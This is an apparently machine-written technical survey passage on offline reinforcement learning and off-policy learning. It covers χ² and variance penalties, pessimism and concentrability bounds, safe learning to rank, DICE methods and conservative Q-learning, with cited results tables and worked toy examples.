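Both penalties apply to the policy as a whole, so neither gives much protection to a small group. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a policy gives all these patients a treatment that μ chooses for them 1% of the time. If the policy otherwise copies μ, its χ² is only 0.001 × 99, or about 0.1, the same as the near-copy's. A log of 10,000 patients would contain about ten with the condition, and there is a 90% chance that none of them received the treatment. The confidence bound can still be correct,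 because even a disastrous treatment for one patient in 1,000 barely changes the average. A low overall χ² therefore doesn't show that the data support the policy's choice for every type of patient, and context avoidance can go unnoticed for the same reason.

### Other ways to penalise distance from the logging policy

Wu and Wang (2018) proposed variational counterfactual risk minimisation, which trains a second neural network to estimate the divergence between π and μ. Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis (2024), in *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, could not reproduce the reported gains. The network gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so the penalty can be too small and the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. The published code also had a bug that mixed up information from two parts of the training process.

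Bakker and colleagues then trained policies to minimise the divergence alone, ignoring rewards, which should have reproduced μ. On every synthetic dataset, the variational method failed to reproduce it. Their alternative, which calculates the divergence directly by averaging Σ_a π(a|x)²/μ(a|x) over the logged contexts, came much closer. For each context x, this sum equals 1 + χ². When they included rewards, the variational method did significantly worse than μ, while the direct penalty and the sample-variance penalty both matched plain IPS. These results support the direct calculation over the variational one, but they don't show that either penalty improves on IPS.

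London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, penalise the squared distance between the new policy's parameters θ and μ's parameters θ₀. The penalty comes from the KL(Q‖P) term in a PAC-Bayes bound. If P and Q are normal distributions over parameters, centred on θ₀ and θ respectively, this term contains ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ₀²), where σ₀² is the variance of P. The resulting penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², can be computed without calculating the estimator's variance.

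They tested it on two sets of images, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The logging policy had learned from 1,000 labelled images. The table gives each policy's average probability of choosing the correct class over ten runs:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| IPS, penalty on ‖θ‖² | 77.8% | 34.8% |
| POEM | 80.6% | 33.4% |
| IPS, penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² | 79.6% | 55.5% |
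| Same penalty, with log π in place of π | 79.8% | 61.4% |

POEM and the distance penalty did not differ statistically significantly on the first dataset. On the second, POEM did worse than μ, while both versions of the distance penalty did much better. London and Sandler attribute this to treating μ as a good starting point, since all the methods began training from a uniform policy. The penalty worked almost as well when they estimated θ₀ from the logged actions. When μ was worse than uniform, however, penalising distance from it did more harm than penalising ‖θ‖².

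### Safe learning to rank

The problem is harder for search engines, because an action is an entire ranking of documents. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose and order five documents from 20, so the probability that μ showed any particular ranking is usually tiny. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) avoids this by weighting individual documents. This relies on the assumptions that a user clicks on a document only after looking at it and finding it relevant, and that the chance of looking at a document depends only on its position. The weight of a click is ρ(d)/ρ₀(d), where ρ and ρ₀ are the probabilities that a user looks at document d under the new policy and under μ.

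Dividing these probabilities by their sum Z gives a distribution of attention over documents. Gupta and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated number of clicks is at most Z(1 + χ²)/n, where χ² is now the divergence between the two distributions of attention. Cantelli's inequality then gives the same kind of penalty as in POIS. This χ² is small when two rankings give the same documents similar prominence, even if the rankings differ. Under a χ² between whole rankings, any two different rankings count as completely unlike.

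They tested the method on three public collections of search queries, with simulated clicks and a logging policy trained on 3% of the relevance judgements. The table shows the quality of the top five results, where higher is better, after 400 logged interactions and after a billion:

| Method | Yahoo!, 400 | MSLR, 400 | Istella, 400 | Yahoo!, billion | MSLR, billion | Istella, billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
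| μ | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Document weights, IPS | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
| Document weights, χ² penalty | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 | 0.730 | 0.480 | 0.706 |
| Ranking weights, IPS | 0.656 | 0.359 | 0.578 | 0.701 | 0.448 | 0.671 |
| Ranking weights, χ² penalty | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.449 | 0.700 | 0.449 | 0.672 |

After 400 interactions, IPS produced worse rankings than μ. The document-level penalty kept the policy close to μ because there was too little data to justify a change, so the policy performed almost as well as μ. On MSLR, the penalised method needed about 350 interactions to match μ, compared with 10,000 for IPS. The penalty shrinks like 1/√n, and with a billion interactions the two methods performed almost identically.

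The penalty on whole rankings was sometimes much worse than no penalty, and strengthening it made the results worse still. Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause was estimating μ's probabilities from the log. The penalty then favoured the exact rankings that μ happened to show, which added noise. The document-level method worked well even with δ = 0.00001, far stricter than the best settings for POIS.

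The simulated users clicked exactly as the method assumes. In his thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) points out that the guarantee fails if real users behave differently. He also introduces proximal ranking policy optimisation, a method whose safety guarantee requires no assumptions about how users click.

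## Pessimism and what the data must cover

The variance and χ² penalties both lower the estimates of policies about which the log contains little information. Both are examples of pessimism, the more general principle of subtracting from each estimate a bound on its error, then choosing the policy with the highest result.

### The pessimism inequality

Suppose we have a bound b(π) on the error of each estimate, and that |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ b(π) holds for every policy at once. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest value of V̂ − b. Then for any policy π,

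V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − b(π) ≥ V(π) − 2b(π)

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. Rearranging gives

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2b(π)

The loss relative to π therefore depends only on how precisely the log determines the value of π. The bounds for all other policies must be valid, but they can be arbitrarily large. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, believe this inequality was already folklore. It follows the same logic as proofs about online algorithms that add a bonus for uncertainty.

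If π̂ has the highest plain estimate instead, the same steps give a loss of at most b(π) + b(π̂), and π̂ may be the policy with the largest b. Buckman and colleagues also cover the cases in between. Subtracting αb, with α between 0 and 1, limits the loss to

(1 + α) b(π) + (1 − α) max b

The penalty has to differ between policies, because subtracting the same large constant from every estimate produces valid lower bounds but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

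Pessimism solves their 1,000-action example, in which all but one of the actions had a single trial. Hoeffding's inequality gives b = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)) for an action with n trials. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Action | Trials | Observed rate | Error bound | Lower bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.967 | 0.99 |
| Tested once, succeeded | 1 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.01 |
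| Tested once, failed | 1 | 0.00 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0.01 |

The greedy choice, the action with the highest observed rate, almost always loses 0.98. In every possible log, the pessimistic choice is the well-tested action, because its lower bound is at least −0.023 and every other action's is at most −1.30. The inequality limits the loss from this choice to at most 0.046, and the actual loss is zero.

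### What pessimism removes

For a single decision, the loss splits exactly into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] + [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)]

The first two parts are the overestimate and underestimate that bounded the loss earlier. Jin and colleagues call the overestimate spurious correlation, because π̂ and the errors both depend on the log, and they call the underestimate intrinsic uncertainty. The third part, optimisation error, is never positive when π̂ maximises V̂.

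For the greedy choice in the 1,000-action example, the three parts are 0.99, about 0 and −0.01, so nearly all the loss comes from spurious correlation. If V̂ is the lower bound instead, they are −0.023, 0.023 and 0. Pessimism ensures that the spurious correlation is never positive, but the intrinsic uncertainty can then be as large as 2b(π*).

The same split works for decisions in sequence. Let Q̂_h(s,a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s at step h, and V̂_{h+1} the estimated value of the states at the next step. Define the error at step h as

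ι_h(s,a) = E[r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) | s, a] − Q̂_h(s,a)

where s′ is the next state. The spurious correlation is then −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h], an average over the states and actions that π̂ visits, and the intrinsic uncertainty is Σ_h E_π*[ι_h].

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it uses the log to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a bound Γ_h(s,a) on the error of that estimate. It truncates the result to the possible range, picks the best action in each state and passes that action's value to the step before. When the bounds are valid, every ι_h lies between 0 and 2Γ_h, so

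V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h]

Only the uncertainty along the best policy's own path appears in this bound.

For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features φ(s,a), they use

Γ_h = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ

where the sum runs over the log's records for step h. If the features merely identify the state and action, this is β/√(N + 1) for a pair that appears N times. With other features, a pair that never appears can still have a small Γ_h because it resembles pairs that do. When the log covers the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks like one over the square root of the number of trajectories. No algorithm can improve on this method's guarantee by more than factors that depend on the horizon and the number of features. The theorem makes no assumption about how the logged actions were chosen, which could even have been adversarial, provided that the rewards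 and transitions come from the real process.

### One covered policy or all of them

To say how much data a guarantee needs, we have to measure coverage. The occupancy of a policy, d^π(s,a), is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Let d^D(s,a) be the corresponding share of the log. The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between them:

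C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

Older guarantees required this coefficient to be bounded for every policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) requires a bound only for the policy that the learned one is compared against, a condition called single-policy concentrability. In the 1,000-action log, the well-tested action has 10,000 of the 10,999 records, so the coefficient for always choosing it is about 1.1. The coefficient needed to cover every policy is 10,999, because each of the other 999 actions has only one record.

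Concentrability also bounds the chi-square divergence. If w = d^π/d^D, the mean of w² over the logged data is 1 + χ². This equals the mean of w under π, which can't exceed the largest w, so 1 + χ² ≤ C^π. A small χ² doesn't guarantee a small C^π, because a rare action can have a huge ratio and still contribute little to χ².

For a bandit without contexts, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing the highest lower confidence bound loses at most

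2 √( C* ln(2K/δ) / N )

with high probability, where N is the number of records, K the number of actions and C* the coefficient of the best action. This follows from the pessimism inequality, since the best action appears about N/C* times. Greedy choice has no such guarantee. For any log size of at least 500, they construct a bandit in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data on average and greedy choice still loses almost 0.3.

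When the best action makes up more than half of the log, the simpler rule of choosing the most common action and ignoring the rewards works better. If the best action's share is two-thirds, the expected loss is at most e^(−0.059N), or about 0.003 with 100 records. This rule fails completely when the best action is not the most common one. A very large penalty turns the lower-bound rule into the most-common-action rule, but no single setting of the penalty achieves the best possible rate in both situations.

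With at least two contexts, the conflict disappears. If there are S contexts, the loss of the lower-bound rule is at most of order

√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N

ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. With 100 contexts and 10,000 records, this expression is 0.11 when C* = 2 and 0.01 when C* = 1. In the latter case the log comes from the best policy itself, and the remaining loss is due to contexts that are missing from the log. The rule therefore imitates a good μ when the data contain little else, without anyone having to tell it that μ is good.

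### Pessimism about whole value functions

Pessimistic value iteration needs an error bound for every state and action, which is hard to obtain for general function classes. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for these bounds by bounding only a policy's value at the initial state.

One pessimistic method starts with a class F of candidate value functions. For a given policy π, it keeps every f in F that is roughly consistent with the log, meaning that f(s,a) is close on average to r + γf(s′,π), where f(s′,π) is the average of f over π's actions in the next state. The policy's score is the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to it at the initial state, and the method selects the policy with the highest score. If π relies on an action that the log doesn't contain and F is flexible enough, some consistent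 function gives that action a value of zero, so π gets a low score, while policies that never take the action are unaffected.

Even the true value function doesn't match r + γf(s′,π) exactly, because the next state is random. To measure the consistency of f, Xie and colleagues therefore compute its mean squared difference from these targets and subtract the smallest difference that any function in F achieves against the same targets. This leaves approximately the error of f without the noise.

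The proof follows the pessimism inequality, with the gap between the highest and lowest consistent values of π at the initial state in place of 2b(π). If F is rich enough, the loss relative to a covered policy is of order

(V_max/(1 − γ)) √( C ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible value and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies. Here C measures how much larger a function's inconsistency can be on the states and actions that π visits than on the log. It never exceeds the largest density ratio, and can be much smaller if the functions generalise well. For the policy that collected the data, C is 1, so the method can't do much worse than that policy when n is large.

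In the linear case with few actions, the guarantee needs fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' by a factor of about the number of features, so about 100 times fewer with 100 features.

To be "rich enough", F must contain a good approximation to the function r + γE[f(s′,π)] for every f in F and every policy π. This strong requirement is called completeness. Adding functions to F can break it, because F must then also contain a good approximation for each new f.

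Searching all policies for the best score is also computationally infeasible. Xie and colleagues' practical version, PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration), alternates two steps. It finds a function f_t that has a low value at the initial state and is still consistent with the log, then updates the policy in every state:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) e^(η f_t(s,a))

where η sets the size of the update. The output is a random mixture of all the policies along the way. The guaranteed loss now shrinks like n^(−1/5) in general and n^(−1/3) in the linear case, so halving it takes 32 or 8 times as much data instead of 4. The 2021 paper did not test PSPI experimentally. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses the original, constrained form of Bellman-consistent pessimism as a component of a method for learning from preferences.

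### Penalising the density ratio

A different family of methods optimises the occupancy d directly. The value of a policy is the average reward under its occupancy, and an occupancy is achievable if the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme. To keep d close to the data, these methods subtract a penalty:

maximise E_d[r] − α E_{d^D}[f(w)], where w = d/d^D

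With f(w) = (w − 1)², the penalty is α times the chi-square divergence between the new occupancy and the log. Using w² gives the same answer, since its mean is 1 + χ². *AlgaeDICE* (2019), an early method of this kind, used ½w² in its main experiments, though the paper notes that other choices might do better. The ratio w compares how often two policies reach a state and take an action there, so it avoids the product of ratios that makes trajectory weights explode.

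The flow constraints bring in a multiplier v(s) for each state, which acts as a value function. Define the advantage of an action as

e_v(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)

For a fixed v, each state and action contributes w·e_v − α(w − 1)² to the objective, which is highest at

w = max(0, 1 + e_v/(2α))

An action with zero advantage keeps its logged frequency, and one with an advantage below −2α gets zero weight. A KL penalty would instead make w proportional to e^(e_v/α). With α = 0.1, an action with an estimated advantage of 1 gets 6 times the weight of an action with zero advantage under the χ² penalty, and about 22,000 times under KL. An overestimated advantage therefore distorts the policy much less under χ². The χ² penalty is used with learned rewards in language-model training for the same reason.

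AlgaeDICE uses density ratios to evaluate and improve a separate policy, while OptiDICE solves for the best occupancy directly. According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), OptiDICE then recovers a policy by multiplying the logged frequencies by the density ratio w and normalising them in each state, if there are finitely many actions. For continuous actions, it trains a policy to imitate the log, weighting each record by w.

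In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved the first guarantee for such a method that needs neither completeness nor coverage of every policy. The candidate functions only have to include the right v and w for the penalised problem, and the log has to cover the resulting policy. Competing with the best unpenalised policy requires the log to cover that policy too, although a variant that caps w relaxes this requirement.

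A simple example shows what can go wrong without the penalty. From the starting state, going left leads to a state with a guaranteed reward of 1. Going right leads to a state with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, but the log contains neither. Both routes have an optimal value of 1, so the unpenalised objective scores them equally, even with unlimited data. A learner that goes right has to guess between the two actions and may get a reward of 0.

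The proof also relies on the penalty's curvature. Because (w − 1)² is strongly convex, any w with a nearly optimal objective must be close to the best w, and the policies derived from the two must also be close. A smaller α weakens this argument, but a larger one moves the solution further from the best unpenalised policy. As a result, getting within ε of the best penalised policy takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ records, and getting within ε of the best unpenalised policy takes on the order of 1/ε⁶. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much data in the first case and 64 times as much in the second.

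Buckman and colleagues criticise penalties on distance from μ more generally. They show that their version of these methods, which they call proximal, is equivalent to using a trivial error bound that treats every action as maximally uncertain. A fixed penalty of this kind remains even when the log is unlimited. Suppose μ chooses an action worth 0.5 in 90% of cases and one worth 0.6 in the other 10%. With a χ² penalty and α = 0.1, the learned policy chooses the better action only 14.5% of the time, however large the log. With a million records, the lower confidence bounds are about 0.498 and 0.595, so comparing them easily identifies the better action.

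Buckman and colleagues' experiments in a small gridworld were consistent with this. Methods that subtracted a bound based on counts approached the best policy as the data grew, but proximal methods did not. For neural networks, they had no usable error bound except the trivial one, so they tested only a proximal method on four simple video games. It imitated near-optimal players and usually improved on more random ones. On Freeway, though, it barely improved on imitation in cases where a method without pessimism was close to optimal. They classify several deep-learning methods, including conservative Q-learning (CQL), as proximal.

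### When greedy and optimistic rules do as well

The pessimism inequality gives a strong guarantee when the log covers a good policy. Xiao and colleagues ask whether pessimism is also better across all possible problems. They study bandits without contexts, where action i appears n_i times, and compare rules that choose the highest value of

(average reward of i) + α/√n_i

A rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when α is zero, and optimistic when α is positive. A rule's worst-case loss is its largest expected loss over all problems with the same counts. For every α in a range symmetric about zero, this loss is at most of order √(ln(K/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the smallest count. No rule can do better than order 1/√n_min, so pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

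Reversing the 1,000-action example shows why. The well-tested action now succeeds 10% of the time and the other 999 succeed 99% of the time. The well-tested action's lower bound is 0.077, still above the −1.30 of an action that succeeded on its only trial, so the pessimistic rule chooses it and loses 0.89. The greedy and optimistic rules choose an action that succeeded on its only trial, and lose nothing. This doesn't contradict the pessimism inequality, because b is 2.30 for each of the best actions, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

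Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do nearly as well on every problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem. With two actions, for example, a rule that favours the first does very well when the first is better and badly when the second is better. For any rule, there is some problem where its loss exceeds that of another near-optimal rule by a factor that grows without limit as the counts increase.

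One justification for pessimism weights each problem by its difficulty, defined as the error in estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. This error is small when the best action appears often in the data. Relative to this error, the loss of the pessimistic rule is at most a constant times √(ln n), while the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules can be larger by an unlimited factor. To do well by this criterion, a rule must perform well where the data cover good behaviour, but it may fail elsewhere.

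Whether that criterion is right depends on where the log came from. Doctors usually choose sensible treatments, so a hospital's log probably covers good behaviour. But in Aouali and colleagues' example with 100 actions, where μ nearly always chose a mediocre one, plain IPS did better than a clipped estimate that kept the policy at μ's choice.

Xiao and colleagues also consider the case where how well an action is tested is unrelated to how good it is. When 5 of 10 actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one record each, their upper bound on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. This is because pessimism needs only one good action to be well tested, whereas optimism needs nearly all the bad actions to be well tested. With two actions, neither rule has an advantage. These figures compare bounds, but in simulations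 the share of problems on which pessimism had the lowest actual loss also approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

### Policies with shared parameters

PSPI updates the policy separately in each state, and its guarantee depends on the number of actions. In practice, a policy is usually a neural network whose parameters affect every state at once, and the actions may be continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) extend the theory to such cases in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*. They take a pessimistic value function as given and ask whether the policy updates succeed.

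Large action sets are the easier problem. After T rounds of PSPI's update, imperfect optimisation adds at most order √(KL/T) to the loss, where KL is the divergence of the comparison policy from the starting policy. This bound can be small even with infinitely many actions.

Shared parameters cause a difficulty called contextual coupling. Suppose there are two contexts, each making up half of the log, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A in both. Action A is worth 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, while action B is the reverse. If the first context makes up 90% of future cases, the best choice is p = 1. If the second makes up 90%, the best choice is p = 0. The same log covers both situations well, with no density ratio above 1.8. But whatever p we choose, the policy's value falls at least 0.4 short of the best choice in one of the two situations. PSPI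 avoids this conflict because it can choose A in one context and B in the other.

Li, Zhang and Jiang prove that for any update rule that uses only averages over the logged states, there is a problem where the loss does not shrink, even with unlimited data, exact value functions and good coverage. Coverage doesn't help because the policy can be better than its comparator in some states and worse in others. These differences can cancel out, so the average difference can be small over the log but large over the states that matter.

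Reweighting the states could correct this, but trajectory weights are too noisy, and estimating density ratios for each new policy often requires the log to cover all policies, a requirement pessimism was meant to avoid. The paper instead adds an assumption called compatible function approximation, which links the value function to the directions in which the policy's parameters can change it. Under this assumption, it derives two updates with finite-sample guarantees. The first fits a least-squares regression and is closely related to the natural policy gradient, a standard method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The second optimises against a worst-case reweighting of the data and allows a poorer match between the value function and the policy. When the comparison policy generated the log, the second update is connected to behaviour cloning,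 which trains the policy to copy the logged actions.

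## Conservatism when values are learned by bootstrapping

No known error bound for neural networks is both reliable and tight, so practical methods use cruder ways to stop a learned Q function from overvaluing actions that the log doesn't cover. Overvaluation is more dangerous here than in a bandit because Q functions are trained partly on their own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. An error in one action's value can therefore spread to states where the log has plenty of data.

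### How one wrong value spreads

For each logged step from state s to state s′ with reward r, Q-learning moves Q(s,a) towards the target

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

The log contains r and s′, but a′ comes from the maximisation. When actions are continuous, a second network, the actor, learns to pick actions with high Q. Either way, μ may never have taken a′ in s′, in which case the estimated value of a′ is a guess.

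Suppose a task has three states, A, B and C, and γ is 0.9. In A, stopping earns 1 and ends the episode, while continuing earns nothing and leads to B, which leads to C. In C, the log contains only one action, finishing, which earns 0.5. A shortcut is also possible there. It earns nothing, but the network happens to value it at 5. The true values below assume the best choices later on:

| State and action | In the log? | True value | Learned value |
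|---|---|---|---|
| C, shortcut | No | 0 | 5 |
| C, finish | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, continue | Yes | 0.45 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| A, continue | Yes | 0.41 | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 |
| A, stop | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The learned policy continues from A, takes the shortcut and earns nothing, whereas a behaviour policy that stopped half the time and otherwise finished would average about 0.7. The learned values match the target for every logged record, so the training error is zero and more records from μ would not change them. The value of 5 need not reflect any pattern in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the maximisation can select a value left over from the network's random initialisation.

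The error can also compound, because an update that raises one of the network's values tends to raise others. If the network's value for the shortcut were always 1.3 times its value for continuing from A, each round of updates would multiply both by 1.3 × 0.81, or about 1.05, and they would grow without limit.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Missing actions are its most obvious source, but the paper lists two others. When outcomes are random, a few records of an action may misrepresent where it leads. Training also weights each action by how often it appears in the log, so the network may fit the new policy's preferred actions poorly.

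They demonstrated the problem with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One DDPG agent controlled the robot, and a second learned only from the first agent's records. In one experiment, the records came from a million steps of training, with a lot of noise added to the actions for variety. In another, they came from a fully trained expert. In a third, the two agents trained side by side on the same records.

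The second agent did much worse than the first in every experiment. When trained on the expert's data, it soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative, because a large gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The gap arose because only the first agent could try the actions and correct its overestimates.

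*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on Atari games, where existing methods did worse than the policy that collected the data.

### Iterative error exploitation

Actor-critic methods alternate many times between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that this repetition makes the errors worse. Let ε(s,a) be the error in the target equation for action a in state s, and suppose that it comes from the log and is therefore the same for every policy. The estimated value is then

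Q̂^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ε(s_t,a_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

The errors act like extra rewards. In the three-state example, ε is 5 for the shortcut and zero elsewhere, which adds 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 to the value of continuing from A. Each round of improvement makes the policy better at collecting these imaginary rewards, which tend to be largest where data are scarce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation.

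Their remedy, the one-step method, stops after one round. It estimates the values of μ itself, so its targets use the next action in the log instead of the one with the highest value. It then improves the policy once, while keeping it close to μ. In the example, it correctly estimates the value of continuing from A as 0.41, and the policy stops there.

They tested three versions on 16 datasets from D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Compared with the best published result from several iterative methods, the best one-step version scored higher on ten datasets, lower on five and the same on one. A more controlled comparison used the same code and the same KL penalty throughout. The multi-step method trains to convergence in every round, while the iterative one alternates single gradient steps:

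| Data | Robot | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | HalfCheetah | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Mediocre policy | Walker | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Mediocre policy | Hopper | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Mediocre and expert | HalfCheetah | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Mediocre and expert | Walker | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Mediocre and expert | Hopper | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
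| Random policy | HalfCheetah | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Random policy | Walker | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Random policy | Hopper | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the iterative method's value estimates on HalfCheetah with actual returns. The Q function from training overestimated the returns. A Q function trained from scratch on fresh data did not have the same upward bias, so the bias came from reusing the same data. The fresh Q function's squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from μ, so distance from the data also makes the estimates less accurate.

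Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, also found that a method with a single evaluation step was competitive on part of D4RL.

One step is sometimes too few. Suppose C instead has two logged actions, one worth 2, which μ takes 10% of the time, and one worth 0. Under μ, reaching C is worth 0.2, so continuing from A seems to be worth only 0.16 and the one-step policy stops. A second round would evaluate the improved policy, which picks the better action in C, making continuing worth 1.62. More rounds spread true information as well as errors, so they help when the log covers enough actions to keep the errors small. This may explain the results with random data. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and mediocre HalfCheetah data, the one-step method needed surprisingly little of the mediocre data to win.

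### Keeping the policy near the data

Most early remedies restrict the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In each state it draws several actions from the model, adjusts each by at most Φ and picks the one with the highest Q. BCQ imitates the log when it draws one action and doesn't adjust it, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when draws and adjustments are unlimited. Its targets also give more weight to the lower of two Q networks' estimates, which penalises uncertain states.

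For small problems with deterministic outcomes, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a version restricted to logged actions does at least as well as μ from any state in the log, provided the log contains whole trajectories. In their robot experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, although plain imitation did better with expert data. Raising Φ on the expert data reduced performance and made the values less stable. Choosing the actions whose values varied least across 4 or 10 Q networks stabilised the values but did not keep the policy close to the expert's actions.

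BEAR and BRAC, both from 2019, restrict the policy by measuring its distance from μ. BEAR uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two distributions, while BRAC uses a penalty such as KL. TD3+BC (2021) is simpler still. Its actor π(s) outputs a single action, and training maximises

E[ α Q(s,π(s))/C − ‖π(s) − a‖²/d ]

where a is the logged action, d is the number of action dimensions and C rescales Q to a standard size. A larger α gives Q more influence and the data less.

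Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured how TD3+BC behaves as α grows, on nine D4RL tasks with four training runs per setting. They compared it with a chain of four actors. The first stays close to the logged actions, each later one stays close to the actor before it, and only the last controls the robot. Each actor in the chain has a quarter of the α shown:

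| α | TD3+BC, mean score | Scores below 20 | Four actors, mean score | Scores below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 66.6 | 0% | 69.1 | 1.9% |
| 3 to 20 | 41.9 | 27.8% | 79.9 | 0% |
| 20 to 80 | 19.3 | 66.7% | 41.4 | 37.5% |

The chain seems to do better partly because it uses one policy to learn values and another to act. Only the first actor supplies the actions in the Q function's targets. In the middle row, that actor's own α is between 0.75 and 5, close to the range that suits TD3+BC. The last actor moves further from the data and scores about nine points more than the first. Anchoring all the later actors to the first one worked about as well on average, so anchoring each actor to the previous one may not matter much. Choi and colleagues did not establish that the chain's Q function is more accurate.

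### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, changes the Q function instead of restricting the policy. For a given policy π, it minimises

α ( E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_μ[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E_μ[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ]

averaged over the logged states. The first term lowers the values of actions that π prefers and raises those of logged actions. The second is the usual squared error. If Q can take any value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives α(π − μ) + μ(Q − y) = 0, or

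Q(s,a) = y − α(w − 1)

where w is the importance weight. Its average under π is 1 + χ², so each update lowers the policy's estimated value in state s by α times the chi-square divergence there. Kumar and colleagues call this quantity D_CQL, and *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it as the Pearson chi-square divergence. Over a whole trajectory the reductions add up, with later ones discounted.

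Suppose that μ takes the shortcut in 1% of visits to C and that, by luck, its logged rewards average 5. For a policy that always takes the shortcut, w is 100. With α = 0.05, the shortcut's value falls by 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, to 0.05. Finishing has w = 0, so its value rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the next policy will finish instead. The example also shows that CQL can overestimate the values of individual actions. It gives a lower bound only on the policy's average value in each state, and only if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The α needed shrinks as the log grows.

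The formula doesn't apply to actions that μ never takes, because w is then infinite. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the squared error anchors the values of logged actions, while the penalty mostly lowers the others. In practice, Kumar and colleagues replace E_π[Q] with log Σ_a e^(Q(s,a)), a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty falls mainly on the actions that currently have the highest values. CQL doesn't require μ's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work.

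With Hopper data from a mediocre policy, CQL's average value estimate was 7.5 below the policy's true return and BEAR's was 4.3 above it. With data from a mixture of policies, CQL's estimate was 10.9 too low and BEAR's about 1,400 too high. Taking the lower of two ordinary Q networks' estimates, a common safeguard in online learning, overestimated the value by 15 million on the mixed data and 26 trillion on the mediocre policy's data.

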